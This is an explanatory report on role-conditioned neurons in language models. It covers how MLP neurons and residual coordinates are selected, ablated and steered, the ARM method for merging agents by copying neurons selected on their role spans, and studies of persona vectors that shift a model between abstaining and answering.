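# Role-conditioned neurons in language models and how they are identified across model families

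## What a neuron, a role and a model family are

A role-conditioned neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activity, or whose effect on the output, changes with a role. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is an expert in some subject and gives it an exam question, then tells the same model that it is not an expert and gives it the same question. Some of the numbers the model computes while answering will differ between the two cases, and a few will differ much more than the rest. Researchers look for the units behind the large differences, switch them off to see whether the answers change, and check whether a model from another developer contains anything similar.

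The literature on role-conditioned neurons is small and mostly dates from 2025 and 2026. Across these papers, "neuron" refers to two different parts of the network and "role" refers to four different things, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one kind of neuron or role for a finding about another.

### Inside one layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. Each of the model's 32 layers adds to these numbers, so the list is a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream, and each entry is a residual coordinate.

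A layer makes two additions. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), then works on each token's list separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the plain form of this block as two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. For one hidden unit the formula is

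a = g(w_in · x)

where x is the residual stream at one token (after a normalisation step that controls its overall size), w_in is the unit's own list of input weights, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The function g is a simple curve such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation at that token. The unit then adds a × w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is its list of output weights, and the output of the whole block is the sum of these contributions. A hidden unit of this kind, with its own input and output weights, is an MLP neuron.

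Most recent open models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has a third list of weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 such models. In SwiGLU, the version in Llama and Qwen models, the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and a small negative number when the input is slightly negative. If the gate product is 3, Swish gives about 2.9. The activation is then about 5.7 if the up product is 2, and about −5.7 if it is −2. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output weights from the residual stream, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add them. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with a slightly different curve.

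Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both a neuron's up weights and its output weights changes the sign of its activation but not its effect on the model. The sign of an activation therefore has no fixed meaning across models, and neither does its scale or the order of neurons within a layer.

Even in work on the feed-forward block, "neuron" can mean slightly different things. *ARM* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on merging several specialised agents into one model, counts the gate, up and output weights at one index as a single neuron, as this report does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) splits each gated neuron into two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, because different input directions produce them. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) defines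 a neuron as any single row or column of a parameter matrix. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports on "pre-activation" neurons in some models, meaning the value before the non-linear function.

An activation belongs to one neuron at one token. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer, or 458,752 in all, so a prompt of 200 tokens yields about 92 million activations. Every study has to summarize these, and the method it chooses affects which neurons rank highest. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses only the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Feng and colleagues take a neuron's largest absolute activation within a stretch of text and average that over many transcripts.

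### Two things called a neuron

Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for an output of the non-linear function, and call individual values anywhere else "units" or "dimensions". Many papers use the term more loosely. Some persona studies call each coordinate of the residual stream a neuron. These coordinates are the easiest values to record because common software libraries return the residual stream after each layer as "hidden states". Other studies, such as *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), define their persona neurons inside the feed-forward block.

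This confusion makes neuron counts ambiguous. If a study selects the top 5% of neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that could mean about 717 MLP neurons or about 205 residual coordinates, depending on what the study counts as a neuron.

The distinction matters more when researchers set the units to zero. Zeroing an MLP neuron removes one of a layer's contributions, which usually affects all 4,096 residual coordinates a little. Zeroing a residual coordinate erases everything that the token embedding and the attention and MLPs of every earlier layer have added to it, and all later layers then work from the altered total. A drop in accuracy after zeroing a coordinate is therefore weaker evidence of a specialised part, because it damages a channel that the whole network shares.

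There is also a mathematical reason to treat the two differently. In a network with two weight matrices and nothing between them, f(x) = x W₁ W₂, one can replace W₁ with W₁O and W₂ with O⁻¹W₂, where O is any rotation matrix, without changing the output. Each intermediate value is then a mixture of the old ones, so no single value had a privileged meaning. Ferrando and colleagues explain that applying a non-linear function to each value separately removes this freedom, which makes individual MLP neurons more likely to mean something on their own. The residual stream has no such function applied to its individual entries. Training may still make a few coordinates special, but the architecture gives much less reason to expect it.

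A polysemantic neuron activates on several unrelated things, such as legal prose and cooking temperatures. For some years, most interpretability researchers thought MLP neurons were normally polysemantic and turned to learned substitutes, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. These are separately trained components designed so that only a few of their many units are active at a time.

Work from 2026 has partly restored confidence in neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a unit's activating examples can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations,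 but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Neurons also did badly on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was really responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never was.

This suggests some caution about using averages to identify role-conditioned neurons. A method that ranks neurons by their mean activity draws on the broad range where they are most mixed, so a neuron it picks out for a role probably has other functions too.

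### Four things called a role

In the most familiar sense, a role is a persona that the prompt assigns to the model. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) gave models role-playing prompts and selected the neurons whose activations differed most between conditions. Assigning a persona changes the wording of the prompt, and a careful design keeps everything else fixed. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) asked every occupational persona the same questions, because a "chemist" who only answers chemistry questions might differ from a "lawyer" only in subject matter.

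Feng and colleagues use "role" to mean a kind of segment in an agent's transcript, not a persona the model is told to adopt. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps with outside tools. Its transcript contains tool calls, actions and a final answer in a fixed data format. The token positions that belong to a role are its role span.

In an older use of the word, from linguistics, a semantic role is the part that a phrase plays in the event a sentence describes, such as who acts, on what, where or when. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, give the example "The dog took a long walk in the park", where the dog is the Agent, the long walk the Patient and the park the Location. They look for "Agent neurons" and "Time neurons" in the feed-forward blocks of small models.

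Finally, a role can be a task or function that a neuron serves. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) worked with 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they built pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributes to the difference.

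"Role-conditioned" means different things in different papers. Feng and colleagues' paper uses it for activations within a stretch of transcript, Griffiths and Musolesi's uses it for the ablation of neurons for a grammatical role, and *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* uses it for answers given in the character of an occupation. Each kind of neuron could also be misidentified for a different reason. A neuron that is active during tool calls may only be responding to brackets and quotation marks. An Agent neuron may be responding to word order, since the doer of an action tends to come early in an English sentence, and a neuron that separates two personas may be responding to a word in the prompt. An experiment that rules out one of these explanations does not rule out the others, so a result about one kind of role does not automatically hold for another. For example, the fact that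 Llama has neurons for addition gives little reason to think that it has neurons for being a doctor.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation means replacing a unit's activation, by zero or by some other value, to see what the model loses. Shilov and colleagues found six MLP neurons, in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after the article "an". They measured the effect of ablation on the model's next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99, while setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they instead kept only these six of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, plus four that are influential on a large share of all prompts, the median divergence was 0.053. Removing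 any one of the six did almost nothing, so a test of single neurons would have missed the group.

Ablating a neuron means choosing a value to replace its activation. Zero may be far from anything the neuron normally produces, in which case the ablation pushes the model into an unusual state as well as removing information. Han and colleagues mainly substituted the activation from the other input in the pair, and got similar results with the neuron's average and with zero. Griffiths and Musolesi instead set the weights of selected neurons to zero before training the model further on questions about semantic roles. This tests whether the model can learn the task without those neurons, which is not quite the same as testing whether a finished model depends on them.

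In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activations and watches whether its behaviour changes. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* extracts a vector for each occupation from the activations of a model answering in that role, then injects it to test whether the role shows up in single answers and lasts over a conversation. A vector added to the residual stream usually changes every coordinate, so successful steering is evidence about a direction, not necessarily about any particular neuron. Researchers can also steer individual neurons. Arora and colleagues steered small sets of MLP neurons to change a model's output on questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state capital.

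### Base models, families and lineages

Developers first create a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further on requests and suitable responses to create an instruction-tuned model. The difference matters most for personas, because a base model may treat "You are an expert" as text to continue rather than an instruction to follow.

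A model family is one developer's line of models with a common design and usually a common tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Llama, Qwen and Gemma are families, and the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined come from six families. Models in the same family can differ considerably in size. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports 17,408 MLP neurons per layer for Qwen3-14B and 25,600 for Qwen3-32B. It reports 14,336 for Gemma-2-9B, the same number as in Llama-3.1-8B. The equal counts don't help match neurons between the two models, because neuron 500 in a layer of the Gemma model is no more related to neuron 500 in the Llama model than to any other neuron.

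A lineage is narrower than a model family. It consists of models descended from the same pretrained weights, such as a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Feng and colleagues worked within one lineage at a time, for instance with three agents that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights without reordering the neurons, so neurons at the same index in two of these models descend from the same original neuron, and the researchers could copy neurons from one model into the same positions in another. Separately trained models have no such correspondence, even when they share a family name. A result that holds across fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model is therefore much easier to obtain than one that holds for both Qwen and Gemma.

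All of these measurements need access to the model's weights and activations. People who use a commercial model over the internet receive only text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so they cannot record a neuron or switch it off. Outside researchers therefore work with models whose weights are public, or train their own. Han and colleagues used six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The largest model that Griffiths and Musolesi trained themselves has about 57 million parameters in its transformer layers. The developers of closed models could run the same measurements on their own systems, but the published work on role-conditioned neurons concerns open-weight models.

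## Neurons selected by their part in an agent's transcript

Agent-Role Merging (ARM), published by Feng and colleagues in January 2026, combines several specialised agents into one model without further training. ARM scores each MLP neuron only within one role's span of the transcript, such as the tool calls. It then copies some of the top-scoring neurons from a specialised agent into the merged model. This also tests the selection, because if the selected neurons carry a skill, a model that receives them should get better at it.

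### Merging agents

An agent fine-tuned for one environment, such as a shopping website, often does badly in another with different tools. Training a single model on every environment is expensive. Model merging instead uses a formula to combine the weights of several fine-tuned models, or experts. Uniform averaging sets each weight of the merged model to the mean of the corresponding weights in the experts. Task arithmetic adds the weight changes from every expert's fine-tuning to the base model. TIES-Merging first discards the small changes and resolves conflicts where two experts moved the same weight in opposite directions.

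The result of merging agents depends heavily on the merging formula. When Feng and colleagues merged three agents fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, the average score over six benchmarks was 41.8% with uniform averaging and 29.3% with task arithmetic. With three agents fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, uniform averaging gave 34.6%, below the 39.6% of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Their explanation is that an agent's success depends on short, rigid pieces of text that merging easily disturbs. In OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks that involve several applications, the agent must write each action in JSON, a strict data format. In one task, a merged model put its whole action inside quotation marks, as if it were ordinary text, so the test software could not parse it and the task failed.

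### How ARM selects and copies neurons

ARM starts from a pool of candidate merges, called backbones, each made by combining the same experts with a different formula. Feng and colleagues used six. ARM uses role-conditioned neurons both to choose one backbone and then to repair it.

The researchers first mark the role spans. Each benchmark has one role, which a simple program finds from the text's format. In τ-bench, where the agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, the role is the tool call. In OfficeBench, it is the final JSON answer. Two more benchmarks, WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and OS (a set of command-line tasks), come from the AgentBench collection. In both, the role is the action and its arguments.

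They then run each model over recorded transcripts and score every MLP neuron. The score of neuron j for a role, its saliency, is

s_j = average over transcripts of ( average over the role span of |a_j(t)| )

where a_j(t) is the neuron's activation at token t and the bars mean that negative values count as positive. Transcripts without a span for that role are left out.

Both averages are plain means, so the score is not the neuron's largest activation in the span. At least one machine-converted copy of the paper shows "max" in place of the inner average, but the original PDF has "mean", and Feng and colleagues also describe an average on their project page. The choice affects which neurons rank highest, because a neuron that is strongly active on one bracket and barely active for the rest of a long tool call would score high with a maximum and low with a mean.

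In each layer, ARM selects the neurons with the highest scores, for example the top 10%, as the role-salient neurons. Because the fraction is the same in every layer, the method cannot show whether a role is concentrated in a few layers. The score also does not compare roles, so a neuron that is highly active on all text will be role-salient for every role.

ARM chooses a backbone by comparing each candidate's role-salient neurons on a benchmark with those of the expert for that benchmark. The Activation-Overlap Score (AOS) is the Jaccard overlap of the two sets, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. ARM averages this score over the benchmarks and picks the backbone with the highest average.

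ARM begins the repair by finding where the backbone falls furthest behind the experts on separate development tasks. For each benchmark where the backbone is weak, ARM lists the expert's role-salient neurons, removes from the list any that are role-salient in the backbone for another benchmark, and copies the rest. To copy a neuron, it overwrites the backbone's gate, up and output weights for that neuron with the expert's. All other weights stay the same. Feng and colleagues call this procedure conflict-aware transplantation.

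### A worked example

Suppose a layer has ten neurons and ARM keeps the top three for each role. One expert handles customer service, where the role is the tool call, and the other does office work, where the role is the final answer.

In this invented example, the score for neuron 4 in the customer-service expert is calculated from two transcripts. In the first, the tool call has four tokens, and the neuron's activations are 1.0, −3.0, 2.0 and −2.0, so the mean absolute value is 2.0. In the second, the call has two tokens, with activations 1.5 and −0.9, so the mean absolute value is 1.2. The neuron's score is the average of 2.0 and 1.2, which is 1.6. The other scores are calculated the same way.

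| Neuron | Customer-service expert, tool call | Backbone, tool call | Office expert, final answer | Backbone, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
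| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Top three | 2, 4, 7 | 2, 7, 9 | 2, 7, 8 | 2, 7, 8 |

For tool calls, the expert and the backbone share neurons 2 and 7, and four neurons appear in at least one of the two sets, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. For final answers the sets are identical, so the overlap is 1. The backbone's mean AOS is 0.75, and it would rank above another backbone whose two overlaps were both 0.5.

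Suppose the backbone is weak at customer service. The candidates for copying are the expert's neurons 2, 4 and 7. Neurons 2 and 7 are also among the backbone's top three for final answers, so ARM copies only neuron 4. That neuron's score in the repaired model may differ from the expert's 1.6, because its input comes from the backbone's earlier layers.

Neurons 2 and 7 are the most active in the backbone for both roles. They may do something that any text requires. They could also contain some of the customer-service skill that merging damaged, in which case ARM cannot restore that part.

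### Results with real agents

Feng and colleagues used 1,240 transcripts from 699 tasks for the selection. None of these tasks were in the test sets, and 500 came from τ-bench. They tested the merged models on the four benchmarks above and on two for which they had no specialised agent: DB-bench, which involves databases, and ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. With the Qwen3-8B experts, AOS picked uniform averaging as the backbone. The table gives success rates in per cent.

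| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-8B | Best expert | Uniform averaging | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 30.5 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| OS | 13.2 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| τ-bench | 32.0 | 43.8 | 19.1 | 28.5 |
| OfficeBench | 2.9 | 37.5 | 49.8 | 44.9 |
| DB-bench | 41.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 47.7 |
| ALFWorld | 24.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Average | 24.0 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

The "best expert" column takes the highest expert score on each benchmark, so no single expert reaches its average. ARM's average is 0.4 points higher. The published tables have no error bars, but a rough calculation treating each task as pass or fail gives a standard error of nearly 2 points for the six-benchmark average, so the 0.4-point lead is not meaningful. The 2.8-point gain over uniform averaging is more promising, though still uncertain. ALFWorld has only 50 tasks, and the improvement there is a single task.

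The τ-bench row is the most informative about tool-call neurons. Merging cut the score from the expert's 43.8 to 19.1, and copying neurons from that expert raised it to 28.5. That recovers 9.4 of the 24.7 points lost, but leaves the merged agent below the original Qwen3-8B. The copied neurons seem to carry some of the expert's skill but not most of it. The rest could be in neurons that ARM protected, in neurons with low scores, or in the attention blocks, which ARM doesn't repair. The OfficeBench score meanwhile fell by 4.9 points, although the procedure was designed to prevent such losses.

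ARM's results look more impressive with the Qwen2.5-7B experts. AOS picked a backbone made by another merging method, Model Stock, which averaged 43.5. ARM raised this to 45.7, while picking the best expert for each benchmark gives 41.2. But fine-tuning had made these experts worse than the original model on the two benchmarks outside their specialities, DB-bench and ALFWorld. The original scored 50.3 and 58.0, while the best experts scored 37.7 and 44.0. ARM's lead over the experts comes entirely from these two benchmarks. On the four with a specialised agent, ARM averages 38.8 and the best experts 41.4. If the original model were also a candidate, picking the best model for each benchmark would give an average of 45.6, almost exactly ARM's score. A single model that matches this is useful in practice, but ARM's lead over the experts is weaker evidence about neurons than it first appears.

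### Whether the roles matter

ARM could work for reasons that have little to do with roles. Feng and colleagues isolated role conditioning in one experiment, which compared the top 10% of neurons selected using every token of the agent's responses with the neurons selected using role spans alone. Using role spans reduced the share of neurons common to different benchmarks from 61% to 41% in the Qwen3-8B pool and from 50% to 43% in the Qwen2.5-7B pool. Less overlap leaves more neurons that ARM can copy without disturbing another benchmark.

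This experiment compares sets of neurons, not the performance of the resulting agents. Some reduction was likely in any case, because full responses contain much ordinary reasoning text, which looks similar in every benchmark, while a tool call and a final answer have different formats. Showing that roles matter for performance would require evidence that agents do worse when the copied neurons are selected without role spans or at random. The researchers reported no such comparison.

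Because each benchmark has only one role, the design also confounds role with topic. A neuron selected for tool calls is also selected on conversations about flights and shop orders. This doesn't matter for ARM's goal, which is only to repair performance on τ-bench. But calling the results "tool-call neurons" would require separating role from topic, using several roles within one benchmark or the same role across several benchmarks.

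The evidence on backbone selection has a similar gap. For the six Qwen3-8B backbones, AOS and benchmark score gave almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.986), and in both pools the backbone with the highest AOS did best. But all six overlaps in the first pool were roughly between 85% and 93%, while two random sets, each with 10% of the neurons, would overlap by about 5%. One of these six backbones averaged only 25.5 on the benchmarks, barely more than the original Qwen3-8B. An expert's role-salient neurons can therefore stay role-salient in a merged model that has lost most of the expert's skill.

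In another test, the researchers varied the fraction of neurons that count as role-salient from 10% to 50%, with and without protection for other benchmarks. Performance fell as the fraction grew, but more slowly with protection. This may be partly because counting more neurons as role-salient also means protecting more of them, which leaves ARM fewer to copy.

Error records give mixed support to the idea that ARM works by repairing formats. In the Qwen2.5-7B pool, Feng and colleagues found that invalid final answers in OfficeBench fell from 9 to 5 out of 106 episodes. The OfficeBench score rose by 3.9 points, or about four tasks, so better formatting could account for the whole gain. In the Qwen3-8B pool, ARM solved about 12 more of the 144 OS tasks, but the share of episodes with malformed actions fell only from 2.08% to 1.39%, a difference of one episode, so most of the improvement must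 have another source. In one OS task, both models issued valid commands, but only ARM's gave the right count.

### Random neurons as a control

A later merging method, described in *AgentPatch* (Shao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), does include a comparison with random neurons. The researchers merged three experts fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text: one for web search, one for operating phone and computer screens, and one for inspecting images. The merged model was weakest at operating screens, so they looked for transcripts in which it failed and the screen expert succeeded. They marked the decisive actions and scored MLP neurons on the tokens in those actions.

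Shao and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its mean activation by the size of its output weights. ARM's score leaves out the output weights, so a neuron with large activations can rank high even if it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Shao and colleagues also made smaller edits than ARM, moving the selected neurons' weights 2% of the way toward the expert's. Like ARM, they protected neurons linked to other skills.

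The edit raised the score on screen tasks from 39.8 to 41.3 and the six-benchmark average from 56.2 to 56.6. When the researchers instead edited random neurons, matching the number in each layer, the scores were 35.7 and 54.4, which favours the selected neurons. Strangely, though, moving random neurons 2% toward the screen expert lowered the screen-task score by about 4 points. Some of the difference may be noise between runs, which a single random draw can't rule out.

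In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) found much less difference between selected and random neurons. They studied four Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. To detect calls with wrong arguments, they scored MLP neurons over the tool-call span by activation times output-weight size and trained a simple classifier on the activations of the top-scoring neurons. The classifier's ROC-AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was between 0.856 and 0.895 in all six models. Classifiers trained on random sets of neurons scored at most 0.011 lower. So information about a faulty call is spread across much of the network, and many neurons can carry it without having any special part in producing the call.

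Ke and colleagues got a clearer result for a different question, whether the model calls a tool at all. They scored neurons at the last token of the prompt. Changing the individual neurons that the classifier relied on most had no detectably larger effect than changing control neurons. But when they combined the outputs of all the selected neurons into one direction per layer, steering along these directions changed how often the model called tools much more than steering along random ones did.

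Shao and colleagues did not run ARM itself for comparison. *BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to add experts to a merged agent one at a time, also does not include that comparison, so neither paper is an independent check of ARM's results.

### Why copying by index works only within one lineage

ARM identifies a neuron by its layer and its index in that layer, which works because fine-tuning models from the same base doesn't reorder their neurons. The residual stream also keeps roughly the same meaning across these models, so the copied neuron receives the kind of input it had in the expert, and later layers can use its output.

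In the worked example, suppose someone renumbers the customer-service expert's neurons so that each number goes up by one and neuron 10 becomes neuron 1. If all the weights move with their neurons, the expert produces exactly the same text, but its role-salient neurons are now 3, 5 and 8 instead of 2, 4 and 7. The overlap with the backbone's set of 2, 7 and 9 drops from 0.5 to zero, and ARM would overwrite neurons unrelated to the ones it should replace.

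Two separately trained models differ in at least this way, and their residual streams usually represent information differently too. Feng and colleagues list among ARM's limitations that the experts must share an architecture and a tokenizer. The experts must also share a lineage.

Feng and colleagues ran the whole ARM procedure separately in the Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B pools and never matched neurons between them. The method therefore worked in both pools, which belong to the same model family, without identifying the same neurons in the two models. Li and colleagues tested their merging method on both Qwen and Llama agents, but they too merged only agents that shared an architecture and tokenizer.

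The selection step has no such restriction, since anyone can score neurons over a tool call in any open-weight model. Ke and colleagues did this in three model families, so they could compare how well the neurons they found detected errors in each.

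## Neurons that respond to an assigned persona

Two studies have examined in detail how an assigned persona changes a model's activations, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Role-Sensitive Neurons* that about 20 units per layer control whether a model answers a question or declines to. Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) found no sign of separate units for different kinds of doctor in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*. Both groups call their units neurons, but the units are coordinates of the residual stream.

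### How Huang and colleagues select coordinates

Huang and colleagues added a fifth option, "E) I am not sure", to every question in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. The persona comes after the question and the options. For an anatomy question, it is either "Now you are an honest anatomy expert" or "Now you are an honest non anatomy expert". A final line then asks for a letter, so both prompts end with the same words.

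The selection starts with the questions on which the two personas give different answers. At each layer, the researchers take the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, h, and calculate

d = average over these questions of ( h_expert − h_non-expert )

In Llama-3-8B, d has 4,096 entries per layer. The method keeps the 0.5% of entries with the largest absolute values, about 20, and sets the others to zero. To steer the model, it multiplies this sparse vector by a number α and adds the result to the residual stream at the last token in layers 11 to 19, where the two personas' activations differ most.

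Suppose a coordinate averages 0.3 under the expert prompt and 0.1 under the non-expert prompt. The difference is 0.2, so with α = 4, the setting that worked best, the edit adds four times that, or 0.8. The edits also accumulate across layers, because what the researchers add at layer 11 is still present when they add more at layer 12.

### What steering does

The table shows results on the extended benchmark for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, in per cent. Abstention is the share of questions answered with E.

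| Prompt and edit | Accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert, no edit | 38.65 | 44.77 |
| Non-expert, random coordinates | 39.70 | 43.36 |
| Non-expert, selected coordinates, α = 4 | 63.22 | 3.73 |
| Non-expert, coordinates chosen by t-test | 61.81 | 5.06 |
| Non-expert, edit to all coordinates | 62.11 | 0.10 |
| Non-expert, selected coordinates, α = −3 | 24.95 | 65.13 |
| Expert, no edit | 63.01 | 6.87 |

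Steering makes the non-expert about as accurate as the expert and slightly less likely to abstain. Reversing the vector makes it abstain more. The selection used questions from this benchmark, but the vector also works on others. On ARC, a set of science questions, it cuts the non-expert's abstention from 43.90% to 0.46%. It also works with other prompt formats. When the persona is in the system message of a chat, the non-expert abstains on only 18.0% of the MMLU questions without steering and 1.0% with steering at α = 3.

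The random control is less informative than it looks. The method picks the coordinates with the largest average differences, so if each random coordinate received four times its own average difference, the random edit was much smaller than the real one. Huang and colleagues don't report the size of the random edit.

Selecting coordinates by t-test worked nearly as well as selecting them by raw difference. A t-test favours coordinates whose difference is consistent from question to question, even if it is small. Editing every coordinate also worked. So these 20 coordinates are not unique, unless the two sparse selections largely overlap, which the paper doesn't report. The results are good evidence for a direction in the residual stream that moves the model between abstaining and answering, and they show that a few large entries are enough to push the model along it. Ranking by raw difference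 may also favour coordinates that vary a lot on any text, since *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found extremely large values in a few coordinates of Llama-3-8B and other models.

### Why zeroing also reduces abstention

Huang and colleagues also set the selected coordinates in layers 11 to 19 to zero. Abstention fell from 44.77% to 23.25% for the non-expert persona and from 6.87% to 4.02% for the expert. It should have risen if these coordinates encoded the model's willingness to answer.

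Huang and colleagues propose that the non-expert prompt actively suppresses answers through these coordinates, and that zeroing them lifts the suppression. But zero is an arbitrary value for a model component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and here it may just happen to push the model towards answering. Suppose a coordinate averages −1.0 under the non-expert prompt and −0.6 under the expert prompt. Setting it to zero raises it past the expert's value, much as steering with a positive α does. If the two averages were 0.6 and 1.0, zeroing would push the model away from answering. Huang and colleagues don't report the averages, so either explanation could be right. Setting each coordinate to its average over both personas would be a better test, because it would remove the information about the persona without favouring either one.

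The experiment shows that the persona also acts through other routes. Setting the coordinates to zero under both prompts removes any difference between the personas at those coordinates, but the gap in abstention falls only from 37.9 points to 19.2. About half of the gap therefore doesn't depend on these coordinates in these layers.

Zeroing the selected coordinates in all layers did much more general damage than zeroing them only in the middle layers. The non-expert's accuracy on the ordinary four-option questions fell from 62.80% to 47.32% with all layers zeroed, and to 60.39% with only the middle layers zeroed. The paper does not compare these results with zeroing random coordinates, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to the selected ones.

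### Whether the persona changes what the model knows

Huang and colleagues argue that a persona changes how readily the model answers but not its knowledge. Their main evidence is conditional accuracy, the share of answered questions the model gets right. Each pair of figures in the table lists the non-expert first and the expert second. The last column is a rough calculation from the published rates, which assumes that accuracy doesn't change on the questions the non-expert was already answering.

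| Model | Abstention (%) | Conditional accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the extra answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 → 6.9 | 69.3 → 67.2 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9 → 14.3 | 74.9 → 73.9 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.7 → 24.7 | 76.5 → 64.9 | 60 |

Conditional accuracy is steady in Llama and Qwen but falls by 11.6 points in Mistral, which may just reflect a change in which questions Mistral answers. With a non-expert persona, Mistral answers only 27% of the questions, presumably the easiest ones for it. With an expert persona, it also answers many harder ones, so its conditional accuracy would drop even if its knowledge were unchanged. The extra answers are right about 60% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options and close to Mistral's 59.4% on the ordinary benchmark with no persona. These results therefore neither refute nor establish the claim about knowledge.

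The four-option questions are a better test because the model can't abstain. On these, Llama-3-8B scored 62.8% as a non-expert, 65.8% as an expert and 67.4% with no persona. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a 3-point gap between the personas is unlikely to be due to chance. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) also reports that every version of an expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, and that the shortest version lowered it least.

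Steering a model that has no persona also changes its answers. With α = 4, Llama's score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 51.0% to 46.0%. With α = −4, Qwen3's MMLU score fell from 71.7% to 67.7%. Neither test has an "I am not sure" option, so a change in willingness to answer can't explain these drops, and the vector must also affect which answer the model gives. The drops are small next to the 25-point gain on the extended benchmark, which comes mainly from reduced abstention.

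### Confidence, or the letter E

The way Huang and colleagues select questions makes the vector harder to interpret. On at least 38% of all the questions, Llama-3-8B answers E ("I am not sure") as a non-expert and another letter as an expert, and these probably make up most of the questions where the two personas disagree. They measure the vector at the last token before the answer, when the residual stream may already contain information about the coming letter. Averaging over many questions should largely cancel the differences between A, B, C and D, so part of the remaining vector could be a signal against the letter E. Moving "I am not sure" to option B would test this, but they don't report trying it.

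Some evidence suggests a broader effect. When a model with no persona rated, from 0 to 9, its willingness to reason about a question, steering raised the average from about 4.9 to 7.6. Steering also increased the probability of the model's preferred answer when the prompt said "Now you are confident" or "Now you are unconfident" instead of naming a role.

The results for free-form answers are less clear. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers counted assertive phrases such as "therefore" and hedges such as "maybe". In Llama, raising α from −4 to +4 increased assertive phrases from 279 to 427, but also increased hedges from 7 to 22. In Qwen3, hedges fell from 722 to 539 and assertive phrases fell slightly. The published ratio of assertive to hesitant language rises in both models, but for different reasons.

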